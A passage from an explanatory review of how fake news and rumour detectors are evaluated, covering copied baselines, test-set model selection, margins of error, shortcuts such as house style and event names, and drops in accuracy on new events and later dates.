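| AMG | GAHR, 2026 | Text, image | 84.3% | 75.5% | 60% | Official or by event group |
| Weibo-17 | GAHR, 2026 | Text, image | 95.5% | 89.7% | 50% | Official or by event group |
| Weibo21 | GAHR, 2026 | Text, image | 92.7% | 78.1% | 51% | Official or by event group |
| Weibo26 | GAHR, 2026 | Text, image | 91.0% | 81.0% | 63% | By event group |
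| Twitter15, four classes | RumorGuard, 2026 | Text, spread | 88.3% | 79.2% | 25% | Random five-fold |
| Twitter16, four classes | RumorGuard, 2026 | Text, spread | 88.2% | 80.4% | 25% | Random five-fold |
| Weibo-16 | RumorGuard, 2026 | Text, spread | 95.6% | 85.3% | 50% | Random five-fold |
| Weibo21, posts with replies | RumorGuard, 2026 | Text, spread | 87.1% | 74.0% | 56% | Random five-fold |
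| PolitiFact, 314 graphs | RumorGuard, 2026 | Text, spread | 92.0% | 86.8% | 50% | Random five-fold |
| GossipCop, 5,464 graphs | GCNFN, 2019 | Text, spread | 96.1% | 90.8% | 50% | Ten-fold |
| PHEME | UMGTN, 2022 | Text, image, replies | 88.1% | | 66% | Random |
| PHEME | UMGTN, 2022 | Text, image, replies | 78.0% | | 66% | Leave-one-event-out |
| Weibo-16 | UMGTN, 2022 | Text, image, replies | 97.1% | | 50% | 80/20 |
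| MediaEval Twitter | UMGTN, 2022 | Text, image, replies | 84.2% | | about 63% | By event |
| Twitter, 554 claims | VGA, 2024 | Text, image, spread | 85.9% | 71.7% | 57% | Five-fold |

AMG is an English dataset of 5,022 posts with images, published in 2025. Cheung and Lam's reported precision and recall imply that about 37% of the MediaEval test tweets were rumours, so labelling every tweet "non-rumour" would have been about 63% accurate. The table leaves out Monti and colleagues' 92.7%, which is an AUC rather than an accuracy. Neither comparison includes Fakeddit, for which *UNITE-FND* (2025) lists 87.0% for a simple convolutional network from 2022.

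GAHR's developers ran the 2026 rerun themselves, and their model came first on five of the six datasets. They probably knew how to get the best results from it. Its lead is often small. On Weibo-17 it scored 95.5% and the mixture of experts MIMoE-FND scored 95.1%, with standard deviations over the five seeds of 0.9 and 1.0 points. In most rows, the published deviations are also nearly identical across measures, which is odd because recall on a small class usually varies more than accuracy does.

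### High accuracy with few fake stories found

MVAE, the 2019 variational autoencoder, was 74.6% accurate on GossipCop in the rerun. Labelling every story "real" would be 76% accurate on the full dataset and, judging by the other detectors' recalls, about 78% accurate on the test stories.

| Model | Accuracy | Fake stories found | Real stories wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
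| Always "real" | about 78% | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| MVAE | 74.6% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 50.8% |
| MIMoE-FND | 82.5% | 28.9% | 2.7% | 63.1% |
| NSLM | 83.7% | 40.9% | 4.5% | 68.2% |
| GAHR | 82.9% | 59.9% | 10.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the recalls for the two classes, so a large class can't dominate it. MVAE was hardly more likely to flag a fake story than a real one. But its AUC was 0.75, meaning it ranked a fake story above a real one about three times in four, so a lower cut-off would have caught more fake stories. The paper also lists a precision of 57.3% for MVAE's fake label, but with these recalls only about a quarter of the stories it flagged could have been fake.

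MIMoE-FND and GAHR have almost the same accuracy but make different mistakes. Given 1,000 stories, of which 220 are fake, MIMoE-FND would find 64 of the fake stories and wrongly flag 21 real ones, while GAHR would find 132 and wrongly flag 83. The accuracies are close because GAHR's 62 extra false alarms nearly offset its 68 extra correct detections. Which detector is preferable depends on how much harm is done by missing a fake story compared with flagging a real one.

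NSLM, which treats different kinds of deception as hidden variables, had the highest accuracy but missed about six in ten fake stories.

### Different data under one name

The table has two accuracies for GossipCop. NSLM, which uses text and images, scored 83.7% on test stories that were about 78% real. GCNFN, the design of Monti and colleagues, scored 96.1% on the balanced graph version of the dataset that Karn and Jensen used. Compared with always answering "real", NSLM made about 25% fewer errors and GCNFN made 92% fewer. This doesn't prove that the way a story spreads is more informative than its pictures, because the two detectors classified different stories.

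The rerun may have used yet another version of GossipCop. The researchers removed articles without images, which by FakeNewsNet's own counts would have left about 91% real articles, not 78%.

Weibo21 has a similar problem. It was released without propagation graphs, so Xia and Jia requested the reply threads from Weibo and recovered complete ones for 5,266 of the 9,128 posts, losing 48% of the fake posts and 37% of the real ones. RumorGuard's 87.1% and GAHR's 92.7% therefore come from different sets of posts, even though both papers call the dataset Weibo21.

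### One model, several scores

Even when the model and the dataset have the same names, a rerun can produce a very different figure:

| Model | Dataset | Earlier figure | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | Weibo-17 | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| MIMoE-FND | Weibo-17 | 92.8% | 95.1% |
| MIMoE-FND | Weibo21 | 95.6% | 90.0% |
| MIMoE-FND | GossipCop | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| Bi-GCN | Weibo-16 | 96.1% | 89.6% |
| Bi-GCN | Twitter15 | 88.6% | 83.7% |
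| Recursive network | Twitter15 | 72.3% | 79.2% |

Xia and Jia did the last three reruns. Some scores rose and others fell, so stricter testing can't explain every change. It may explain part of MIMoE-FND's drop on Weibo21, where Liu and colleagues had used a 90/10 split and reported the best test score from any round. Miao and colleagues list a third set of figures for MIMoE-FND: 92.6% on Weibo-17, 94.1% on Weibo21 and 89.6% on GossipCop.

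The drop for Bi-GCN is harder to explain, because Bian and colleagues also used five random folds, and Xia and Jia tuned every competing model's settings on each dataset. Their results also change the ranking. Bi-GCN's lead over the recursive network on Twitter15 shrinks from 16.3 points to 4.5, and on Weibo-16 the recursive network is ahead, with 90.9%.

The choice of baseline figure for MVAE affects how much progress a new detector appears to make. Cheung and Lam list MVAE at 82.4% accuracy on Weibo-17, and *UNITE-FND* still reported that figure in 2025. A new detector with 90% accuracy would beat MVAE by 7.6 percentage points using that figure, but by only 0.3 using the rerun's 89.7%.

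### Baselines copied from earlier papers

The 82.4% figure is still reported because researchers often copy published scores for competing models instead of running those models again. Cheung and Lam write that they took all their competing models' results from the corresponding papers. *Rumor Detection with Self-supervised Learning on Texts and Social Graph* (2022) reports new runs for only two competing models and takes the other results from one earlier paper. Copying saves computing time and avoids the risk of understating a model's accuracy by tuning it poorly. But the copied score may come from a different data split or a different version of the dataset or even the model.

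Liu and colleagues list an accuracy of 89.2% on Weibo-17 for SpotFake, a 2019 detector that combines BERT with VGG-19, and *IDO* lists identical figures. Both report a recall of 96.4% for fake posts and 65.6% for real ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, those recalls would give an accuracy of 81.0%. The published 89.2% is possible only if about 77% of the test posts were fake, and the precision figures imply the same share. A detector that labelled every post fake would then have scored about 77% on that test set, compared with about 50% on the full dataset.

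Two more copied rows have similar problems:

- **EANN:** Cheung and Lam list 64.8% on the MediaEval Twitter set. This is the score of the version without the event classifier, and the full model reached 71.5%.
- **SAFE:** Liu and colleagues list 83.8% on GossipCop, which matches the original result from a chronological split. They used a different split for their own model.

Copying results from earlier papers is riskiest when the claimed gain is small. *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) reports 95.4% accuracy on Weibo21 for its detector, DMIL, 0.7 points above DAMMFND, a detector that adapts to a post's subject. The results for six of the seven detectors compared with DMIL, including DAMMFND's 94.7%, come from their original papers. In the 2026 rerun, DAMMFND scored 90.2%, which is 4.5 points lower, a difference more than six times DMIL's claimed gain.

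### Choosing the stopping point on the test data

Training produces a slightly different network after every round, so researchers have to choose which one to report. If they choose the one with the highest test score, that score is partly due to luck on those particular posts.

Suppose a network's true accuracy is 90% after each of 50 training rounds, and the test set has 1,000 posts. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of about 0.95 points. If the 50 scores were independent, the highest would average about 92.1%, although the network never improved. In practice, every round is tested on the same posts and the network's weights are similar from round to round, so reporting the highest score adds less than 2.1 points, but it always raises the reported accuracy.

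Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, measured the effect of choosing a training round by its test score in the related task of detecting unusual graphs, such as rare molecules. They compared the round with the best test score against the final round of the same run. Across 12 detectors and nine datasets, choosing by test score raised the average AUC by 5.12 points on a scale of 0 to 100. When they chose the round using half of the test graphs and measured AUC on the other half, about half of the gain disappeared, the part linked to choosing and reporting on the same graphs. The rest came from having labels to guide the choice, and these detectors would not have labels in real use.

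Fake news detectors train on labelled examples of both classes, so the effect could well be smaller for them. The practice may still be common in graph research generally. Lu and Yan found that eight of the 14 other code bases they examined used test labels to choose the round or the model's settings.

Papers on fake news detection often describe their methods too briefly to rule out that the test data also guided training or model selection, which can inflate reported accuracy. The papers on VGA (by Bai and colleagues), Bi-GCN and RumorGuard describe five folds and early stopping, but no validation set separate from the fold that provided the final score. Stopping when the validation loss levels off is a milder form of this problem than picking the best test accuracy. Karn and Jensen call their results validation accuracies, so GCNFN's 96.1% may also be slightly high.

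A separate validation set avoids the bias. The 2026 rerun used one for the datasets its researchers split themselves. The audit in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* also used one, and it built its vocabulary from the training data alone, so nothing about the test articles affects the model before the final measurement.

### How large is the margin of error?

A test set is only a sample of the posts that a detector might face. A rough 95% confidence interval for accuracy is p plus or minus

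margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured accuracy and n is the number of test items. VGA scored 85.9% on 554 Twitter claims. One of the five test folds has about 111 claims, so the margin for a single fold is 6.5 points. Pooling all five folds reduces it to 2.9 points, which gives an interval from 83.0% to 88.8%.

VGA's lead over Bi-GCN is also 2.9 points, but Bi-GCN's score is uncertain too. If the two models had been tested on separate samples of 554 claims, the margin of error for the difference would be 4.3 points, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.4 points in Bi-GCN's favour to 7.2 in VGA's.

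A paired test could narrow this range because both models classified the same claims. Claims that both got right, or both got wrong, provide no evidence about which is better. If VGA alone was right on b claims and Bi-GCN alone was right on c, the margin for the difference is

1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

VGA's lead amounts to about 16 claims. If the models disagreed on 40 claims, with VGA right on 28 and Bi-GCN on 12, the margin of error would be 2.2 points and the lead would be unlikely to be due to chance. If they disagreed on 100 claims, with VGA right on 58 and Bi-GCN on 42, the same lead would be smaller than the 3.5-point margin of error. Bai and colleagues don't report how often the models disagreed, so readers can't tell which case is more accurate.

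Detecting small gains requires much larger test sets. With accuracies near 95%, an unpaired comparison would need about 7,400 test posts to distinguish a difference of 0.7 points from zero, and Weibo21 has only 9,128 posts in total. A paired test might need fewer, but it requires both models' predictions, which are rarely available when a baseline's accuracy is copied from another paper.

These margins cover only the variation from the choice of test items. Scores also vary with the random seed used in training, with standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 1.6 points in the 2026 rerun. The formulas also treat every claim as independent, but a detector that misjudges one post about an event will often misjudge the others, so 554 claims about a few dozen events would provide less evidence than 554 unrelated ones.

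## Which clues unrelated to truth raise the scores?

A precise, reproducible score doesn't show what a detector has learned. If the fake and real items in a dataset differ in a way unrelated to truth, a detector can use that difference to predict the labels. Researchers call such a clue a shortcut. The street name in the Harrow Lane example was one, and the missing images for GossipCop's fake stories are another. A shortcut works on test items from the same dataset but fails wherever the clue no longer predicts the label.

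### The ISOT audit

The ISOT "Fake and Real News" corpus is a popular set of English articles, mostly about politics, on which papers often report accuracies above 99%. It pairs 21,417 real articles from the news agency Reuters with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Yuvraj Verma, an independent researcher, examined three leaks that give the label away:

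- Real articles have the subject "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have one of six others. A classifier that sees only this field has an F1 of 1.000.
- The name "Reuters" appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones.
- After a random split, 19.4% of the test documents also occur word for word in the training set.

Closing these leaks hardly lowered the score. A simple classifier using weighted word counts had an F1 of 0.9935 before the clean-up and 0.9814 after it. This drop of 1.21 points comes from the agency name and the duplicates alone, because even before the clean-up the classifier used only titles and body text. Verma's summary incorrectly attributes the drop to all three leaks.

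The remaining clues are matters of house style. The words that count most towards "real" include "said" and weekday names, which are typical of agency reports. Those that count most towards "fake" include "video", "featured" and "getty", which come from the way websites present and credit pictures. After Verma deleted the 1,000 words with the largest weights, F1 was still 0.926. Training on only 543 articles, 2% of the usual number, gave an F1 of 0.933.

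Deleting words has so little effect because many weak clues remain. Suppose an article contains ten words that are each twice as common in Reuters reports as elsewhere. If the words were independent and the odds started out even, together they would make the odds 1,024 to 1 that the article came from Reuters. Without three of them, the odds would still be 128 to 1. Real words are not independent, but the average article contains about 190 of the words and word pairs that the classifier uses.

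More training data of the same kind would not solve the problem, because no publisher in ISOT has both true and false articles. A classifier can fit the labels just as well by detecting Reuters articles as by detecting true ones, and Reuters articles are much easier to learn to detect. GossipCop has a similar weakness, since all its real stories come from E! Online.

### New topics and another dataset

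To see what happens when the clues change, Verma trained classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. The real articles were about US politics in training and world news in testing, and the fake ones also came from different subject categories. A chronological split provided a second test. The table compares the best of four linear classifiers with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million weights:

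| | Random split | New topics | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of test articles that are fake | 46.1% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
| Linear classifier: F1 | 0.9905 | 0.8067 | 0.9774 |
| Linear classifier: F1 with 46.1% fake | 0.9905 | 0.9427 | 0.9914 |
| Linear classifier: average precision | 0.9995 | 0.9475 | 0.9964 |
| DistilBERT: F1 | 0.9993 | 0.2592 | 0.9922 |
| DistilBERT: F1 with 46.1% fake | 0.9993 | 0.6886 | 0.9985 |
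| DistilBERT: average precision | 1.0000 | 0.8711 | 0.9999 |

On new topics, the linear classifier's F1 fell by 18 points. Fake articles may have become rarer, the cut-off may have been in the wrong place, or the classifier may have become worse at telling fake from real. Verma used three calculations to separate these causes. Removing real articles at random until 46.1% of the test set was fake again, with the cut-off unchanged, raised F1 to 0.9427. Choosing the best cut-off for the original test set raised it to 0.8887. Average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, fell by 5.2 points. Verma concludes that rarer fake articles and the cut-off caused most of the fall in F1, but that the drop in average precision shows the classifier also became worse at telling fake from real.

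The conclusion holds up, but Verma wrongly treats average precision as unaffected by the rarity of fake articles. A random ranking would score about 0.46 on the first test set and 0.12 on the second. Rarity still explains little of the loss, because average precision was 0.9964 in the test on later dates, which has almost the same share of fake articles as the test on new topics.

Judging by its precision and recall, the linear classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of real articles on new topics, up from 0.6% under the random split. Because real articles outnumbered fake ones by more than seven to one, these false alarms made up 30% of everything it flagged. A better cut-off would avoid some of them, but finding it requires labelled articles on the new topics.

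DistilBERT did better than the linear classifier on the random split but much worse on new topics, where it flagged about 77% of the real articles as fake. The best possible cut-off would have raised its F1 on new topics from 0.26 to 0.80, so much of the drop was due to the cut-off. But its average precision, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, also fell by 12.9 points, about 2.5 times the linear classifier's loss, and stayed below the linear classifier's in all five training runs. Validation did not reveal the problem because the validation articles came from the training topics, and DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995. The experiment tested one fairly small language model with standard settings, so larger models may behave differently.

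Neither classifier's score fell much on later dates, probably because the publishers' house styles barely changed during the period. A chronological split can therefore miss this kind of shortcut.

Verma also trained three classifiers on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, a set of short political statements with PolitiFact ratings. Their ROC AUCs were between 0.54 and 0.57, close to chance, and none was as accurate as always answering "real", which would score 56.4%. The test reflects differences in length as well as house style, because the average LIAR statement has 18 words and the average ISOT article has 415. Still, the results give no evidence that the classifiers had learned anything about truth that carries over to other data.

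### When one modality is enough

Shortcuts can also make one modality of a multimodal dataset unnecessary. Researchers can check this by training the same detector on the text alone and on the image alone. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, did this with CLIP embeddings. The last column gives the better of two ways of combining text and image:

| Test data | Text only | Image only | Text and image |
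|---|---|---|---|
| MediaEval Twitter | 74.7% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| COSMOS | 72.6% | 64.4% | 66.9% |
| Fakeddit | 90.9% | 90.1% | 95.1% |
| VERITE, three classes | 43.7% | 34.8% | 52.1% |

On the MediaEval set, a detector given both text and images did worse than one given only images. Many of the pictures are edited, and each appears with dozens of tweets, so a detector can learn to ignore the text. When Papadopoulos and colleagues paired one photo with three different captions, the combined detector's prediction didn't change. They chose settings on the test set to make their results comparable with earlier papers, which had done the same. When they used a separate validation set instead, the image-only detector still scored higher, at 81.0% compared with 77.3% for the combined one.

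The text-only detector scored highest on COSMOS, a balanced set of 1,700 captioned images. One reason may be the wording of the captions. *MultiCaption* (2026) reports that 56% of the out-of-context pairs contain a negation expression. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined 200 random pairs and found that in 41% the image only loosely illustrated a claim that was false by itself.

They built VERITE to make both modalities necessary. It has 1,000 image-caption pairs based on articles from Snopes and Reuters fact-checkers. In one example, a genuine photo shows a railway bridge that collapsed near Murmansk in June 2020, and a false caption places the event in the Russia–Ukraine war of 2022. The researchers added a photo of another collapsed railway bridge, in Chile:

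| | Murmansk photo | Chile photo |
|---|---|---|
| Caption: Murmansk, June 2020 | True | Out of context |
| Caption: the war in 2022 | Miscaptioned | Not used |

Papadopoulos and colleagues call this modality balancing. The true caption appears under two labels, but a text-only detector must give the same answer both times, so it gets at least one wrong. The Murmansk photo also appears under two labels, so an image-only detector gets at least one of those wrong.

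Balancing limits how well a detector can do with text or images alone, but either can still help. The false caption and the Chile photo each appear only once, so a text-only detector that recognised every false caption could still reach 67.6%, and a perfect image-only detector could reach 66.2%. To make false captions harder to recognise, the researchers reworded them to resemble the true ones and removed words such as "supposedly". Text alone reached 43.7% and images alone 34.8%, while always choosing the same class would score 33.8%. Text and images together reached 52.1%, but found only a third of the miscaptioned images.

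VERITE offers less protection against these clues when researchers reduce it to two classes. With only true and miscaptioned pairs, the text-only detector reached 64.8% and the best multimodal one 64.5%. Papadopoulos and colleagues advise against using this version but have reported results on it in later papers.

### Later results on VERITE

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in *Similarity over Factuality*, tested how well simple similarity scores could detect false pairs of photos and captions. They used each photo to search the web for text and each caption to search for images, then measured how closely the photo, caption and search results matched one another. Their detector AITR uses these scores and reached 93.3% accuracy on NewsCLIPpings, a dataset in which the false pairs are genuine news photos with captions from other stories. The true pairs come from four large news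 outlets, so a search often finds the original article, which makes a close match a sign of truth.

The same clue fails when a false caption concerns the right photo. On VERITE, AITR detected only 13% of the miscaptioned images. The false captions matched the retrieved text better than the true ones, with a median similarity of 0.46 against 0.32, perhaps because widely shared false claims leave many copies online. The researchers conclude that their models depend mainly on shortcuts. *SAFE-MR* (2026) likewise describes similarity to evidence as only a proxy for factual support.

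In a third paper, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, trained a detector called LAMAR on false captions written by a vision-language model. LAMAR tries to rebuild the embedding of a photo's original caption, and a large difference from the actual caption suggests that someone changed it. It uses no web evidence. The table gives the best results in the three papers, leaving out any for which the researchers used part of VERITE to choose the model:

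| Detector | Three classes | True or out of context | True or miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only, 2023 | 43.7% | 50.6% | 64.8% |
| Text and image, 2023 | 52.1% | 72.7% | 64.5% |
| AITR with web evidence, 2024 | | 81.0% | 51.8% |
| LAMAR, 2025 | 54.2% | 76.3% | 66.0% |

The rows for 2023 combine the best scores from differently trained versions. Detectors have clearly improved at spotting a photo from the wrong event, but on miscaptioned images LAMAR beats the 2023 text-only detector by only 1.2 points, or about eight of 676 pairs. Higher scores on artificial test data are a poor guide to progress. When the researchers varied LAMAR's training data and tested two older detectors on those variations, accuracy on artificial captions had a slight negative correlation with accuracy on VERITE.

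### Reversing the clue

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, measured shortcuts in text by reversing them between training and testing. They tested seven detectors on 16 benchmarks, including PHEME, Twitter15, PolitiFact and GossipCop. The possible natural shortcuts were sentiment, style, topic and perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For example, the training set might contain negative fake stories and positive real ones, while the test set contains the reverse. A detector that relied entirely on sentiment would get every test item wrong, so accuracy can fall far below 50%.

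With sentiment reversed, the accuracy of a detector based on the language model DeBERTa fell from 89.7% to 31.0% on PHEME but only from 90.0% to 85.0% on PolitiFact. With perplexity reversed, its accuracy fell from 79.1% to 25.6% on GossipCop. In several other cases accuracy stayed the same or rose. The individual figures are unreliable because the test sets seem to have been very small. For example, 89.7% and 31.0% match 26 and 9 correct answers out of 29.

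Wan and colleagues then used a language model to inject shortcuts by rewriting the texts. It gave them a positive or negative sentiment, a formal or informal tone, or simple or complex words, and the researchers again reversed the pairing at test time. The table gives average accuracy over all 16 benchmarks. CATCH is a detector designed to resist misleading clues, and Mistral is a general language model that received no training on the datasets:

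| Injected difference | DeBERTa | DeBERTa, repaired | CATCH | CATCH, repaired | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.2% | | 78.2% | | 53.9% |
| General rewriting | 11.2% | 36.2% | 16.9% | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| Sentiment | 19.2% | 45.4% | 17.0% | 51.0% | 51.9% |
| Tone | 6.7% | 52.5% | 14.9% | 63.1% | 54.3% |
| Word choice | 6.4% | 56.9% | 16.1% | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Author's age | 74.6% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 72.6% | 54.5% |

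These are worst cases, because the injected clue matched the label in training and contradicted it in testing. They show that the detectors relied on an easy clue rather than on other information in the texts. DeBERTa even became better at classifying sentiment in two unrelated datasets without being trained to do so. The author's simulated age did little harm, probably because the rewriting failed. Human experts could hardly tell which age or gender the language model had been asked to imitate.

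Mistral was not trained on the examples in which the clue matched the label, so it could not learn the clue, and its accuracy was only slightly above 50% throughout. Its results are therefore weak evidence for Wan and colleagues' claim that the general language models are robust to shortcuts.

The "repaired" columns show the best result from the paper's remedy, in which a language model paraphrases or summarises every text, or makes its tone or sentiment neutral, before both training and testing. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 838%, but the absolute gains are less dramatic because the starting accuracies were so low. DeBERTa regained about two-thirds of its lost accuracy when the shortcut was word choice, and about 43% when it was sentiment, which still left its accuracy below 50%. Rewriting also slightly lowered accuracy where there was no effective shortcut to remove,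 as in the last row.

### When style and source are evidence

One objection to this research is that readers also use style and source, with good reason. An outlet that has often published false stories deserves more suspicion than one that rarely does. But an outlet's record is evidence about its stories as a group and doesn't show which ones are false. Suppose 60% of one outlet's stories are false and 5% of another's. A detector that recognises only the outlet would flag all the accurate stories from the first and miss all the false ones from the second. Such a detector could still help a fact-checker decide what to read first.

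Such a detector also needs training data in which the source predicts truth about as well as it does in real use. In ISOT the source predicts the label perfectly, because every Reuters article counts as real and every article from other outlets as fake. Verma suggests building datasets with true and false stories from the same publisher, for instance by including retracted or corrected articles. Researchers could then measure how much the source adds to the score and whether the detector can distinguish true from false stories within one outlet.

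Style is weaker evidence than a publisher's record because people can change it without changing the claim. Human reviewers found that about 91% of the rewritten texts in Wan and colleagues' study had kept their original truth value. Style could still help detect false stories by careless writers who don't disguise it, but the same clue would make a false story written like a news agency report look more credible.

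Using only one modality can also be legitimate. An image-only detector may be enough when someone has pasted a shark into a photo of a flooded street, and a false claim with a decorative picture needs only a text detector. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest sorting posts by the kind of claim they make, then choosing a text-only, image-only or multimodal detector for each.

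## Do detectors work on new events and later dates?

The names and places in a news event are among the easiest shortcuts for a detector to learn, but they don't help it classify posts about a new event, because nobody has labelled any of those posts yet.

### How a random split leaks events

The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Wu and Hooi counted 80 posts about it, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. The 80 posts make up more than a fifth of the dataset's 372 true rumours. A random split in Wu and Hooi's proportions would put about 54 of them in the training set and 18 in the test set. A detector would need only the actor's name to label nearly all 18 correctly, as with the street name in the Harrow Lane example.

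The same leakage occurs in other events. *Evolving to the Future* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Twitter15 event in which 46 of 48 posts contain the words "white house" and "rainbow". Events with more than five posts make up over 70% of both Twitter15 and Twitter16.

The leak is especially strong in these two datasets because Ma and colleagues labelled most posts with the verdict on their event. In PHEME, journalists labelled individual stories within each event, so event names such as "Ferguson" or "Ottawa" are less predictive of the label.

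### Eight detectors on unseen events

Wu and Hooi tested eight detectors on random splits and on event-separated splits. Four use the spread of a post, including Bi-GCN and the tree-structured recursive network, and four are language models that read text, including BERT. The accuracies are averages over 20 runs:

| Dataset | Events | Random split | Event-separated split | Bi-GCN, event-separated |
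|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 298 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% | 42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 182 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% | 44.3% |
| PHEME, 973 posts | 9 | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% | 43.4% |

All three datasets have four classes here, so random guessing would score 25%. Every detector did better than that, but some only barely. Bi-GCN had the best event-separated accuracy on all three datasets, but it was still below 50%.

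A much simpler network did better on Twitter15, reaching 48.7%. It averages the word counts of a post and its comments and ignores who replied to whom. Elaborate detectors' advantage on random splits therefore seems to come mostly from fitting the training events more closely.

The PHEME result is harder to interpret because the mix of labels varies a lot between its nine events. Part of the drop may come from which events are in the test set.

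### Spread patterns that identify the data source

Detectors can still use shortcuts when the training and test sets contain different events. Twitter15 and Twitter16 combine several older collections with news from verified media accounts so that the classes are equal in size. Some sources supplied posts of only one class, and posts from different sources spread differently.

In Twitter16, all the tweets from one source, an early version of PHEME, are labelled true. They drew an average of 308 comments and reposts over 185 hours, while the averages for the other three sources were between 338 and 623 over 567 to 1,215 hours. A detector can therefore learn to label tweets with small, short-lived cascades as true, when those features actually identify the tweets' source.

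To test how much can be predicted from interaction patterns alone, Wu and Hooi trained a random forest on just two numbers, the count of interactions and the time they covered. When the training and test data came from different events, it scored 44.2% on Twitter15 and 55.6% on Twitter16, beating all eight detectors on both. On PHEME, which comes from a single source, it scored 26.9%, about the same as guessing.

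A graph-based detector could use this pattern, so its score on Twitter15 or Twitter16 may be too high even when the training and test sets cover different events. This evidence doesn't prove that Bi-GCN or any other detector used the pattern.

### Training on earlier posts

Mu and colleagues used chronological splits instead, with detectors that read only the source post. They reduced all the datasets to two classes, so guessing gives about 50%. The table shows macro F1 for BERT and for logistic regression, a simple classifier based here on weighted counts of words and phrases:

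| Dataset | Posts | Logistic regression, random | Logistic regression, chronological | BERT, random | BERT, chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 742 | 85.0 | 56.4 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| Twitter16 | 410 | 89.3 | 48.7 | 91.5 | 47.2 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 80.9 | 63.9 | 84.8 | 73.7 |
| Weibo-16 | 4,664 | 90.1 | 77.9 | 91.2 | 87.5 |

On Twitter15 and Twitter16, BERT did about as well as guessing. On Weibo-16, its score fell only 3.7 points from the 91.2 reported on the random split. The drop may actually be 4.7 points, because the precision and recall reported for that split suggest that 91.2 is a misprint for 92.2.

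One possible reason for the drops is that random splits put near-copies of the same post in both the training and test sets. Mu and colleagues counted test posts that differed from a training post by only two or three words. Their counts of BERT's correct and wrong answers also make it possible to work out its accuracy without these posts:

| Dataset | Near-copies, random split | Near-copies, chronological split | Accuracy, random split | Same, without near-copies | Accuracy, chronological split |
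|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter15 | 35 of 149 (23%) | 3 of 148 (2%) | 91.9% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| Twitter16 | 26 of 83 (31%) | 6 of 82 (7%) | 94.0% | 93.0% | 58.5% |
| PHEME | 181 of 1,161 (16%) | 39 of 1,161 (3%) | 87.1% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Weibo-16 | 129 of 933 (14%) | 41 of 933 (4%) | 93.0% | 92.4% | 89.4% |

BERT classified nearly all the near-copies correctly, but leaving them out lowers its accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.4 points. Deleting duplicates therefore wouldn't fix a random split, because two posts about Paul Walker can share little besides his name, and the model can classify one from the other using the name alone.

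### Dataset size and the number of events

Mu and colleagues suggest that time matters more in small datasets. Performance fell far more on the two datasets with hundreds of posts than on the two with thousands. A larger training set usually covers more stories, so any single name is less useful for lowering the training loss, and the network is more likely to learn clues that many stories share. Training on eighty posts about one death helps the network classify posts about other stories little more than training on one of them would.

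But the number of posts is a poor measure of variety. This version of PHEME has nearly four times as many posts as the full Twitter15, yet covers only five events. The drop on PHEME is probably smaller because the chronological split doesn't fully separate those events. *Lifelong Evolution* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists them in time order with their sizes. If they don't overlap in time, the Charlie Hebdo shooting accounts for about 690 of the 1,161 test posts and about 800 of the training posts. When Mu and colleagues left out one whole event at a time, BERT's F1 was 70.7, three points lower than on the chronological split.

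Less encouragingly, scores on Weibo-16 may hold up because its non-rumours come from mainstream media, whose style could remain recognisable from year to year. ISOT had the same weakness, and a chronological split hardly lowered its scores either. Training on smaller samples of Weibo-16 would help separate the effects of size and style, but Mu and colleagues didn't try this.

### Comments and images don't solve the problem

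A detector that also uses comments, user profiles or images might depend less on the wording of past rumours. Mu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets*, tested this on five datasets. They trained each detector on older posts and tested it on newer ones, then did the reverse.

The hierarchical transformer in the table reads the post and its comments in order. Weibo-20 is a newer collection of 6,068 Weibo posts, and Sun-MM has 2,374 tweets with images. Twitter15 and Twitter16 have all four classes here.

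| Detector | Dataset | Random split | Older to newer | Newer to older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-GCN | Twitter15 | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Bi-GCN | Twitter16 | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| Bi-GCN | Weibo-16 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Hierarchical transformer | Weibo-16 | 95.5% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
| Hierarchical transformer | Weibo-20 | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| Text and image | Sun-MM | 85.3% | 70.7% | 82.1% |

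All the detectors did worse on both chronological splits than on the random one. On Sun-MM, the 70.7% accuracy on newer posts is no better than always choosing the larger class, which would score 71% on the whole dataset. Images also reveal which event a post is about, because people tend to illustrate the same story with similar pictures. The accuracy of a detector using only images fell from 72.6% on the random split to 65.5% on newer posts.

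The size of the drop also depends on which period is in the test set. On Weibo-16, the hierarchical transformer lost less than a point on newer posts but 16 points on older ones, while on Weibo-20 the larger drop was on newer posts. A single chronological split therefore gives a rough estimate of the drop.

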